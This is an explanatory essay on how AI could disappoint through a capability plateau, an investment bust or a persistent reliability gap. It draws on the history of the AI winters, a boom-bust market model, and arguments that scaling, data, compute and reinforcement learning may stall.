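# Futures in which AI disappoints: stalled capabilities, an investment bust and unreliable products

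## Three ways AI could disappoint

Artificial intelligence (AI) could fall short of expectations in three ways. The best systems could stop improving, funding for them could run out, or the products could remain too unreliable for anyone to safely hand work over to them. People who talk about an "AI bubble" or AI "hitting a wall" tend to conflate these outcomes, although they have different causes and hurt different people.

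In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts and judged it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at recent rates, or accelerate dramatically. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) came to much the same view in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace.

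### The basic vocabulary

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as writing text and computer code and interpreting images. Developers train the model instead of writing its rules by hand. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called parameters, step by step against large amounts of data until the model does better at a chosen objective. Compute is the amount of calculation needed to train or run a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, whereas developers of closed models only sell access.

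Prediction error falls in a fairly regular way as developers add parameters, data and compute, and a scaling law is a formula fitted to that relation. Hobbs and colleagues report that training compute for frontier models has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. They also stress that scaling laws are patterns in past data and do not guarantee useful gains in future. Developers now get much of their improvement after initial training, for instance by letting a model compute for longer before it answers.

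A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. A related measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. The horizon depends heavily on which success rate is used. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites a horizon of 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026, from the testing organisation METR, at a success rate of around 50%, which means the model fails about half of the tasks of that length. In the same month, Bengio and colleagues used a stricter bar and wrote that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions on their own) could "reliably" complete some programming tasks of about half an hour.

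Capital expenditure, or capex, is what companies spend on long-lived assets, which in AI means mostly data centres and the chips in them. It is easy to confuse with share prices, which are what investors pay one another for stakes in companies. A company's share price can halve while all its data centre construction continues.

### Scenarios, forecasts and critiques

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a date and a probability so that events can prove it wrong. A scenario is an account of how a future could unfold, with causes and dates, which its writers present as possible rather than predicted. Governments use scenarios to check whether a policy would still work if their expectations were wrong. The scenarios from Hobbs and colleagues and from the Government Office for Science have no probabilities attached. A critique is an argument that a forecast or claim is wrong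 or unsupported, and the critic need not say what will happen instead.

A single newspaper article can contain both a forecast and a critique. Milmo's *‘We could hit a wall’*, published in the Guardian in January 2026, quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's loose forecast that a stall was possible but unlikely. It also quotes the computer scientist David Bader, who compared enlarging today's models to building taller ladders to reach the moon. Bader's remark is a critique because he gives a reason to doubt that the present method leads to human-level AI, without predicting what it will lead to.

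### What each disappointment consists of

A **capability plateau** is a lasting period in which the best AI systems gain little or no ability on tasks they cannot yet do, despite continued efforts to improve them. Models may still become cheaper, faster or more pleasant to use during a plateau. In the OECD paper's "Progress Stalls" scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025, while companies go on building applications and more people adopt them. Hobbs and colleagues compare this to passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. The paper treats a slowdown as a separate scenario. Hobbs and colleagues concede that a strict plateau is less plausible than a slowdown, because even weak returns from larger models would probably bring some improvement.

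A plateau would disappoint developers first, since they have announced data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars, betting that more compute will keep producing gains.

An **investment bust** is a sharp and lasting fall in the money flowing into AI, including capital spending, loans and funding rounds for private companies. A fall in share prices alone does not count. A bust disappoints shareholders and lenders, but not necessarily users, who might even gain from the data centres left behind. *The economic impact of AI*, an essay on the physicist Richard Jones's blog Soft Machines, makes this point with the dot-com bubble, after which the infrastructure could still earn returns, though not for the people who had paid for it.

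The **reliability gap** is the difference between what a system can do on a good attempt and what it does every time. Researchers can measure it by comparing pass@k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task at least once in *k* attempts, with pass^k, the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^k is *p*^*k*. With *p* = 0.9 and *k* = 10, pass@k is practically 100% and pass^k is about 35%. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes the gap between the two measures as substantial for current agents.

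How much this matters depends on who is checking the work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note that unreliable output burdens users with checking it. Fortune (2026) quotes them as saying that an agent with a 90% success rate and unpredictable failures can be a useful assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system. Unreliability therefore disappoints employers who hoped to take people out of a process. It also bothers the public, and was the most frequent concern about AI in an Anthropic study of over 80,000 people that Rabanser and colleagues cite.

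### How they come apart

Any of the three can happen without the others, but one can also cause another. Bengio told Milmo that a stall in research could cause a financial crash, since many investors expect advances to continue at the current pace. Unreliable products may also sell badly, which weakens the case for further spending.

November 2026 was a clear example. NDTV Profit's *AI Stocks Are In Their Deepest Reset Yet* (2026) reports that the US index of chip shares had fallen 40.1% from its peak, while analysts still expected the four largest US cloud companies to raise capex from about $730 billion in 2026 to $935 billion in 2027. Investors were worried about debt and profit, according to The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (2026). Meanwhile, the models kept improving. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days that month, according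 to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports a new leader on an independent index that combines several benchmarks.

AI models can also become more capable without becoming much more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months on two benchmarks and found that accuracy rose steadily while reliability improved only slightly. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI described capability as accelerating while reliability lagged, according to VentureBeat's summary of its annual survey. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the top place on the same independent index in November, it also had the best result on a test of factual recall that penalises invented answers. Its score was 54 on a scale from −100 to +100, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini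 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

Products could also become dependable even if capability stalls. Rabanser and colleagues treat reliability as independent of raw capability, so a modest system can be highly reliable on the tasks it suits. In one version of the OECD paper's stall scenario, "simple AI agents" do routine computer work acceptably well. In the "Plateau" scenario from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, AI hits technical limits and US investment stalls, but smaller models prove useful in narrow applications.

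| Capability plateau | Investment bust | Wide reliability gap | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Models improve on tests while products stay untrustworthy, as Rabanser and colleagues found |
| Yes | No | No | Models stall while firms profit from existing ones: the "simple AI agents" of Hobbs and colleagues, with investment holding up |
| No | Yes | No | None |
| Yes | No | Yes | "Progress Stalls" by Hobbs and colleagues, in the version where investment stays high |
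| No | Yes | Yes | Nearest case: shares collapse while models improve, as in November 2026, though capex had not fallen |
| Yes | Yes | No | Nearest case: "Plateau" by CFG, with small models in narrow uses |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | "Crash and burn" by Soft Machines |

The empty row is plausible because improving and dependable products could find buyers and still be unprofitable. In "Crash and burn", numerous rival models, many of them open, destroy the large companies' power to set prices, and the same thing could happen to products that work well. Higher interest rates could also bankrupt companies that had borrowed too much.

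### Look-alikes

A deliberate slowdown would produce the same headlines as a plateau, but in a slowdown developers know how to go further and choose not to, or not yet, whereas in a plateau they keep trying and fail. Some developers announced deliberate pauses in 2026. A slowdown can affect markets much as bad news about the technology would. AI and chip shares fell worldwide in September 2026 after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development, according to Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026). Outsiders may struggle to tell a slowdown from a plateau, because a company's public results stay flat if it withholds its best model.

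A ban stops development by law. Hobbs and colleagues count policy among the possible causes of the stall they describe. This makes sense for a planner who only needs to know what systems will exist in 2030, but it is misleading for judging the technology, since a government can lift a ban and progress might then resume at once. Partial restrictions are harder to classify. Local limits on data centres, for example, leave research legal but make compute scarcer, so any resulting plateau would be partly political.

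The last look-alike is an economic crisis caused by AI working too well. In the scenario that Citrini Research published in February 2026, AI replaces so many office workers that incomes and spending fall. In a milder version, share prices can fall because AI is improving, which could be mistaken for evidence of technical failure. The Investing News Network review describes how software shares slumped in early 2026 after Anthropic released Claude Cowork and added tools for legal and sales work, because investors feared that AI agents would reduce software companies' sales. Chip shares fell again in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a cheaper model.

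### Compared with what, and for how long

Whether AI disappoints depends on what people expected of it, and expectations differ enormously. David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, wrote that nothing short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks, would justify the investments then proposed for the coming decade. The technology analyst Benedict Evans told Milmo that generative AI could transform advertising, search and software without AGI, and that the spending was not outrageous compared with the $600 billion a year that goes into oil and gas extraction. That comparison is already out of date, because four cloud companies alone were on course to spend more than that in 2026. Evans could be right about the technology's usefulness and Cahn about the returns, in which case AI would please most users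 but ruin some investors.

If AI capabilities froze at their late-2026 level, much change would still follow. The Government Office for Science expects that companies could keep finding gains by fitting existing systems into their work, and that routine tasks would increasingly be automated even in futures with weaker AI. Its two scenarios of slower progress differ on the effects: limited adoption brings minimal economic benefit in "Slow Burn", while "Open Frontier" has considerable job losses. Jones's "Excel in prose" scenario compares language models to spreadsheets and has productivity growth perhaps doubling. Hobbs and colleagues, who used information up to October 2025, illustrated their stall with a four-hour time horizon for software tasks in 2030. METR's 12-hour figure had passed that by February 2026, so a plateau that began now would be well above the one they described.

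None of the three labels has an agreed minimum duration, and any threshold is partly a matter of judgement. For a plateau, two years seems a reasonable minimum, since a few months without gains would prove little. Over that period, new flagship models from several developers would have to show no real gain on tasks that earlier models failed, even though training effort had not fallen and the benchmarks still left room for improvement. The OECD scenario, for comparison, lasts for most of five years.

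Share prices are a poor sign of a bust. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy in technology companies, fell into a correction by the end of March 2026 and was back at record highs by May. A better test is whether capital spending and outside funding both drop well below the previous year's level and stay there for at least four quarters. An AI winter, in which funding and interest collapse for years, would require an even longer decline.

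The reliability gap already exists, so the question is how long it has to persist before it counts as a lasting disappointment. The 24 months that Rabanser and colleagues studied are a worrying start, particularly as the Princeton tracker reports moderate gains in highly structured settings and barely any on open-ended tasks. But their evidence predates the flagship models of November 2026. If employers were still checking most of what agents produce after another two or three years of work aimed directly at reliability, it would be hard to dispute that the disappointment was lasting.

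## Earlier collapses in AI funding

Funding for AI research has collapsed twice, in periods known as "AI winters". Historians disagree about the exact dates, but usually put the first at about 1974 to 1980 and the second at about 1987 to 2000. Both followed promises that researchers could not keep, but their immediate causes differed, and much useful work continued through both.

### Machine translation and the Lighthill report

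The first large cut in AI funding was in machine translation. During the Cold War, the US Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation wanted Russian documents translated into English. In 1954, Georgetown University and IBM publicly demonstrated a system with a vocabulary of only 250 words, and newspapers greeted it enthusiastically. Ten years later the agencies still had no system that worked without human editors, so they had the National Academy of Sciences set up an Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC).

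ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) treated translation mainly as a purchasing decision. The committee estimated that the government spent roughly $13 million a year on translation, and it found no shortage of translators. One federal service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. In one test, people who read unedited machine translations of physics papers were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing improved the output, but Georgetown's edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary ones and cost more.

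In its report, ALPAC put past spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years, and many histories repeat this figure. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, checked the report's appendix and argued that $12–13 million was more likely, since much of the military money had probably gone to computer equipment.

The committee wanted some language research to continue. A letter at the front of the report proposes $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, because reviewers feared that the report alone might end support for that field too. But substantial US funding for machine translation disappeared for about twenty years, according to Hutchins. Nelson (1967), writing in the journal Science, found only a few US institutions with machine translation projects.

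ALPAC probably gets too much of the blame. Hutchins notes that projects at two universities ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and that Georgetown received no funding after 1963. Two other projects continued into the 1970s. He agrees that the translations were poor, but faults the committee for considering only the US government's need for Russian documents. Researchers in Europe and Japan, who had other needs, kept making progress.

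In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed the whole of AI in 1973. He concluded that no part of the field had produced "the major impact that was then promised" (quoted in Wilson 2025, *NLP Meets the World*). His main technical objection was combinatorial explosion. The number of possibilities a program has to search multiplies with each extra step, so a method that solves a toy puzzle can be far too slow for a real problem. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, replied that AI researchers had recognised this from the beginning. They had not solved it, however. British AI research shrank to a few universities. Large-scale funding returned only in 1983, with the government's £350 million Alvey programme.

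In the United States, politics also played a part. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder, had let leading AI laboratories spend millions of dollars largely as they liked. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 required it to fund research with a direct military purpose. In 1974 DARPA cancelled a speech-recognition contract at Carnegie Mellon University worth $3 million a year. The agency had hoped for a system that could take commands from a pilot, but the researchers' system only understood words spoken in a particular order.

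DARPA's Ron Ohlander gave a milder account in a 1984 panel discussion, published as *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). He was not there at the time, but as he understood it, DARPA had sacrificed the speech programme to newer projects and left most of its AI work intact. The historian Thomas Haigh goes further and argues that there was no first AI winter. Membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. This growth suggests that interest in AI did not collapse, so the 1970s count as a winter only if a collapse in funding is enough.

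### The expert-systems boom and a warning

Funding returned in the 1980s because of expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. The best known was XCON, which Carnegie Mellon developed for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. It saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985, corporations were spending over $1 billion a year on AI, mostly on in-house teams.

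Governments also invested in AI. Japan set aside $850 million in 1981 for its Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could hold conversations, translate and reason. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which had spent $100 million on 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985. In *21st-Century AI*, Menzies (2003) describes soaring conference attendance and a huge boom in startups, and compares the unrealistic expectations to those of the dot-com years.

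The term "AI winter" seems to have first appeared in print through a panel at the 1984 annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened with a worst case in which, within five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative would collapse, the Japanese project would go nowhere, every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. He said "some" already called this the AI winter, but he thought even a milder version was unlikely.

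Later histories credit panellists with describing a chain reaction, similar to a nuclear winter, in which researchers become pessimistic, the press picks up their mood, funders make severe cuts, and serious research ends. This chain does not appear in the transcript from McDermott and colleagues. Roger Schank, also of Yale and one of the people usually credited with describing it, rejected the part about the press, which he called "completely and utterly irrelevant". The chain is still plausible, because funders often cannot judge technical work and have to rely on what others say.

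Schank worried about large companies, which were setting up AI groups whose staff had often done little more than read a book on the subject. He expected that when these groups disappointed, company presidents would complain to the most senior people in the Defense Department, who could cut off research money.

Other panellists were less worried. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted that disappointment would lead to cuts. He argued that people who had expected too much would become better informed, as long as a reasonable share of the systems proved useful. Ohlander expected many failures and a shakeout among companies, but thought government funding would probably increase.

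### The second collapse

Events came closer to Drew McDermott's worst case than to his own forecast. The first market to collapse was the one for Lisp machines, expensive computers built to run Lisp, the programming language that most US AI researchers preferred. In 1987, ordinary workstations from companies such as Sun Microsystems became a cheaper alternative, and an industry worth half a billion dollars disappeared within about a year. This is weak evidence about whether AI worked, because even satisfied users of expert systems had good reason to stop buying Lisp machines.

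Expert systems were expensive to update, could not learn, and made absurd mistakes when given unusual inputs. By the early 1990s even XCON had become too costly to maintain.

Government support also fell. In 1987, a new head of DARPA's computing office dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and cut AI funding deeply. The Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 without meeting its original goals. *Artificial Intelligence* (1994), in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, reported that the term "artificial intelligence" had once attracted venture capitalists but had become a liability, and that companies now hid their use of AI. As early as 1984, a businessman said that his company was trying to drop the term.

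The DARPA cut does not fit Schank's account particularly well, since it seems to have come from the new director's own view of the technology rather than from complaining company presidents. The AI researcher James Hendler later offered a different explanation, which Wilson summarises as three conditions that coincided:

- **Earlier cuts:** The US government had reduced AI funding in the 1970s, but the effects took five to ten years to appear because approved projects ran their course.
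- **Disowned successes:** Researchers stopped treating expert systems as AI and moved to topics where they had made less progress, so the field got little credit for what worked.
- **Cheaper hardware:** The computers needed to run AI became much cheaper and easier to own, which upset the established order in research.

The third condition fits the fate of Lisp machines well. The first is harder to accept as stated, because DARPA's new money arrived in 1983, during the supposed delay. Hendler's conditions are also difficult to apply to the present, and Wilson concedes that judging whether they exist now is partly subjective.

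### A mathematical model of boom and bust

All these explanations rely on particular events, such as a damning report or a cheaper computer. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter*, show that a market could also boom and bust without any outside shock. Their model of a single market follows supply *x*, demand *y* and investment *z*, where a prime mark means the rate of change:

- *x*′ = *bz* − *dx*
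- *y*′ = *ry*(1 − *y*/*u*) − *αxy*
- *z*′ = *αxy* − *cz*

Investment adds to supply, which otherwise decays at rate *d*. Demand recovers at rate *r* towards a ceiling *u*, and falls as supply meets it. Investment grows in proportion to the demand being met, *αxy*, and otherwise fades at rate *c*. The important parameter is *α*, which sets both how quickly supply satisfies demand and how strongly the resulting sales attract new investment.

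In this cycle, sales attract investment, which expands supply until it has used up most of the demand. Sales then drop, investment dries up and supply shrinks, which gives demand time to recover and start the next boom. With the values that Roman and Bertolotti chose, a product never takes off if *α* is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005 the market settles down, and above that it cycles indefinitely.

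They then connect ten technologies in a network, each linked to about five others. A technology's ceiling never falls, and it rises when its neighbours are more developed, at a speed set by a diffusion rate *σ*. This represents how progress in chips, for example, creates new uses for software. In the combined model, too much investment or too much diffusion produces erratic booms and busts that generally grow larger until demand collapses to zero. With *α* held at 0.001, raising *σ* from 0.001 to 0.005 destabilised the market. Tiny differences in the starting conditions also led to very different paths, so the timing of a bust would be hard to predict even if the model were correct.

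The formula for the single market suggests why diffusion is destabilising. The value of *α* at which cycles begin is inversely proportional to the ceiling *u*, so raising the ceiling fivefold lowers the threshold from about 0.005 to 0.001. A growing market can therefore become unstable even if investors' behaviour doesn't change.

Roman and Bertolotti's model does not show whether AI is heading for a bust. They picked its parameters to illustrate typical behaviour and did not fit them to data. They compare the results by eye with 6.1 million trades in non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, but many other mechanisms could produce similar spikes. To know which side of the threshold AI is on, someone would have to measure *α* and *σ* for it. The model also leaves out debt and share prices, and it assumes that supply uses up demand as a meal uses up hunger, which is doubtful for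 a tool that people use every day. It does show that a bust need not involve a technical failure. Roman and Bertolotti claim only that a new winter is "structurally plausible", and they describe the model as "not predictive in a temporal sense".

Roman and Bertolotti's policy advice is less convincing. They recommend slower investment and more diffusion through open standards and shared knowledge. The model supports slower investment, but more diffusion can make its full version unstable. They argue that open standards could also make the network less dependent on a few highly connected hubs, which would raise the threshold for instability. They do not show which effect would be larger.

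### What continued through the winters

Much AI work continued through the winters. A battle-planning system called DART survived DARPA's cuts and reportedly saved enough money during the Gulf War of 1991 to repay everything the agency had spent on AI. Carnegie Mellon's speech research, which had disappointed DARPA, contributed methods to later commercial products, and the speech-recognition market reached $4 billion by 2001. According to Hutchins, one of the unimpressive programs that ALPAC examined was probably a forerunner of the translation system SYSTRAN.

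Neural networks, the approach behind today's frontier models, had a separate winter. Mainstream interest faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's book *Perceptrons* (1969) stressed the limits of single-layer networks, the simplest kind. Theoretical work continued with little money, and large-scale interest returned in the mid-1980s, shortly before the expert-systems market failed. A bust in one approach to AI can therefore coincide with progress in another, and people watching only the funding would have missed the revival of neural networks, which was the more important development.

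### How well the analogy holds

Some of the old weaknesses remain. Expert systems were unreliable on unusual inputs, and editors had to correct machine translations, much as employees now check the work of AI agents. Cheaper substitutes still threaten expensive hardware, and the fall in chip shares after Moonshot AI's release in July 2026 was a mild version of what happened to Lisp machines. Funding is also concentrated again. Three agencies once paid for most US machine translation, and four cloud companies now account for a large share of AI capex, so a decision by even a few funders to spend less could matter a great deal.

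The most common objection to the analogy is that private money has replaced state grants. That distinguishes today from 1966 and 1973, but much less from the 1980s, when corporations were already spending heavily. Private money also may not be safer. No single committee can withdraw all of it, but investors can pull out without waiting for a two-year study.

Revenue and users are better reasons to expect a different outcome. Machine translation in the 1960s had few readers, mostly in government, and hardly any commercial income. AI developers now have large revenues and hundreds of millions of users, who know from experience what the products can do. A critical report would therefore do less damage than ALPAC's did, and John McDermott's argument that partial success keeps people interested is stronger now than it was in 1984. A bust is still possible if revenue falls far short of what companies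 have spent.

The sums are also much larger now, with the four cloud companies' expected capex for 2026 hundreds of times what corporations spent on AI in 1985, even after inflation. The earlier winters mainly hurt researchers and specialist firms, but a bust on today's scale could spread through the economy, as the railway and dot-com busts did. In any case, two winters are too few to estimate the probability of a third.

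## The arguments that capabilities will stall

Researchers and critics give five main reasons why AI capabilities might stop rising, and these support different outcomes. One is a hard ceiling, a level of ability that current methods cannot exceed however much developers spend. Another is slower growth, in which models keep improving but gain less each year. Bengio and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and much more slowly once they had found the easy ones. A third is a pause, in which existing methods stop producing gains and progress resumes when somebody finds a new method, as happened with neural networks in the 1980s. Only a ceiling or a long pause would produce a capability plateau.

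### Diminishing returns from compute

The oldest argument comes from the scaling laws themselves. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how badly they predicted the next piece of text. This error is called the loss, *L*. With enough data and a well-chosen model size, it depended on training compute *C* as follows:

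*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

*C*₀ is a constant that depends on details such as how the researchers split up the text. The small exponent makes the curve very flat. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by only 11%, and halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times more compute. Later fits have replaced these exact numbers, but the curve they give is not much steeper. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that the curve must level off before the loss reaches zero.

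In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord questions how impressive scaling is. The argument for a stall is that ability depends on loss, loss falls extremely slowly as compute grows, and nobody can multiply budgets forever. He notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, a method that needed 70 times the resources for each visible improvement would count as a failure. Ord cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but argues that they have not changed the exponent relating loss to compute. If compute also grows fivefold a year, loss halves roughly every five years.

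The standard reply is that loss is a poor measure of ability. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake. The longest task it can complete with success rate *s* then has about this many steps:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

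A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. Raising its accuracy to 99.9%, an improvement of less than one percentage point, gives it the same chance on a 693-step task, which is ten times as long.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because when *p* is close to 1, *H* is inversely proportional to the error per step, so doubling the task length requires halving that error. If step errors fell as slowly as loss, each doubling would take a million times more compute. Step errors seem to have fallen much faster than that. METR's time horizon for software tasks doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, which under this formula means that step errors fell more than threefold each year. Better algorithms and new kinds of training probably explain much of this drop.

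Larger models do help, however. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, told them which words to look up each turn, and asked for a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but the larger ones stayed accurate for many more turns, and the benefit of size did not appear to diminish. Even so, the best model's accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first.

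Researchers disagree about how well compute predicts a model's abilities. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that a simple power law described accuracy on several popular benchmarks for models with up to 17 billion parameters. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes the relationship between loss and ability as "not always predictable or even monotonic", so ability can fall while loss improves. Accurate predictions would not by themselves make scaling worth the money. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

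Under the 2020 formula, if compute grows fivefold a year for two more years, the loss will fall by about 15%. The argument therefore predicts that by 2028 larger training runs will bring modest gains at enormous cost, so progress will slow but not stop. Its weakest premise is that small reductions in loss bring only small gains in ability. Ord himself accepts that the real-world value of AI may grow much faster than the technical measures improve.

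### Running out of text

Larger models also need more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish if developers enlarge the model but not the dataset. The public internet holds about 10^13 tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, and Bengio and colleagues report that some training sets are already approaching this size. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, reportedly said, "We've achieved peak data and there'll be no more."

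Yu and Xiong open *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) with that remark, and cite a projection that the next frontier needs about 100 times more compute and ten times more data. Human text would then cover only about 10% of what developers want. Training on the same text again gives little benefit after about four passes. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that heavy repetition causes severe overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and performs worse on other data.

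A stall also requires that nothing can replace the missing text, which is the part of the argument most open to challenge. Yu and Xiong trained models of 400 million to 2 billion parameters on a tenth of the ideal amount of data. They had another model reword the text or turn it into new formats, such as questions and answers. They rewarded this second model for writing well, staying faithful to the source, and covering what the first model had not yet learned. The rewritten text was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as simple repetition. At the two larger sizes, the method worked better than training on an equivalent amount of fresh human text.

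These models are tiny compared with frontier models, so the result may not hold at larger scale. The rewriting model was also trained on far more text than the models that learned from its rewrites, so it may have added outside knowledge despite being rewarded for faithfulness. A frontier developer has no rewriting model trained on far more text than the model it is building.

Developers have other options. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes how developers with spare compute can get more from a fixed dataset by limiting overfitting, training several models and combining their predictions. The best combination beat the best ordinary model by an average of over 9% on three benchmarks, although returns still diminished. Video could supply at least 100 times as many tokens as text, but a video frame contains less meaning than a paragraph. In mathematics and programming, models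 can write their own solutions and check them, but where answers are hard to check, training on synthetic text risks model collapse, in which errors build up over successive generations of models.

If the shortage is serious, the models of 2028 will know little more about obscure subjects and rarely written languages than those of 2026, even if they are much better at mathematics. The results from Yu and Xiong suggest that developers have so far used their text badly, so a complete halt for lack of data is unlikely.

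### Power, chips and money

The argument from compute is that fast progress has relied on training compute growing about fivefold a year, and that physical limits will prevent this growth from continuing. At that rate, training runs in 2030 would be roughly 3,000 times larger than those of 2025. The figures in Bengio and colleagues, based partly on estimates by Epoch AI, mostly suggest that growth on this scale is possible.

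| Limit | What continued growth requires | What looks feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 4–16 gigawatts for the largest training runs of 2030 | About 10 gigawatts in the United States |
| Chips | 10,000 times GPT-4's training compute by 2030 | 100,000 times |
| Money | $1–10 billion for a next-generation training run, up from about $500 million | Depends on investors |

Power is a tighter constraint than chips, because the upper part of the range exceeds what the United States can probably supply. A chip factory takes three to five years to build, so most of the factories that will supply chips in 2028 must already exist or be under construction. A company can increase its compute faster than the industry for a while by buying a larger share of all AI chips. But one estimate already puts a single company's share at 10–40%, so a larger share could multiply its compute by ten at most.

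Money is probably a more serious limit than electricity, since investors might refuse to pay for larger training runs long before the power ran out. At constant prices, a run 3,000 times larger than a $500 million one would cost $1.5 trillion, or $150 billion if the price of compute fell tenfold.

That would slow progress without stopping it. Researchers sometimes multiply growth in compute by gains in algorithmic efficiency to get growth in "effective compute". If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows 15-fold. If growth in compute dropped to twofold, effective compute would still grow sixfold. Assuming each tenfold increase improves ability by the same amount, progress would be about a third slower. But the contribution from algorithms is uncertain. Estimates range from twofold to sixfold a year, and experts disagree about whether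 these gains can last.

If compute is the bottleneck, the largest training runs of 2028 should use well under 25 times as much compute as those of 2026. The claim that physical limits will restrict training compute that soon has the weakest evidence. Bengio and colleagues think that neither power nor chips will prevent growth at current rates before 2030, as long as investment continues.

### Training by automatic checking

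Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning (RL). In its most successful form, a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. This works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare a number with the right answer or run code. A program cannot easily check whether a business strategy is wise.

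The argument for a stall is that recent gains depend on training with tasks that are easy to check, that skills learned this way do not carry over to tasks that are hard to check, and that most valuable work consists of the latter. If so, progress would continue in a few subjects and stop elsewhere.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested whether skills learned from mathematics training carry over to other tasks. They trained two open-weight models, with 12 and 14 billion parameters, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one model improved while the other got worse.

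Their explanation is that RL mainly makes a model favour strategies that worked in training. If *P*₀ is the probability that the model chose a strategy before training, their simplified theory gives the following result for a new task:

chance of a valid strategy = *P*₀(favoured and valid) / *P*₀(favoured)

Training can help a model with one new task and make it fail at another. Suppose a model uses strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and training favours A and B until the model no longer uses C. If the ratio of A to B stays the same, the model's chance of choosing correctly rises from 30% to 37.5% on a new task that needs B, and falls from 20% to zero on one that needs C.

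Some of their measurements fit this picture. Across 240 questions, the average number of different strategies in the 14-billion-parameter model's answers fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after RL. In mathematics, the trained models usually solved more problems on the first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts. However, on a task called BoxNet, which the untrained model rarely solved, RL raised success from 3.8% to 9.9% on the first attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024 attempts. In 12.7% of its answers, the trained model used a strategy that had not appeared in 16 attempts by the untrained one.

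Those strategies could be new or merely rare, and the theory cannot show which, because it assumes a fixed set of strategies. Two mid-sized models and 200 training steps are also weak evidence of what frontier developers could achieve, since those developers can train on many more kinds of task.

Cost is a separate problem. Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, and reached an estimate in three steps:

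1. **Longer reasoning:** Letting the model use 100 times more compute when answering raised its score on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%.
2. **More RL:** Using 100 times more compute for RL only raised the score from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times more.
3. **A new generation:** Each new GPT generation used about 100 times more compute for initial training. Matching that gain takes roughly 1,000 times more compute when answering, or a million times more RL.

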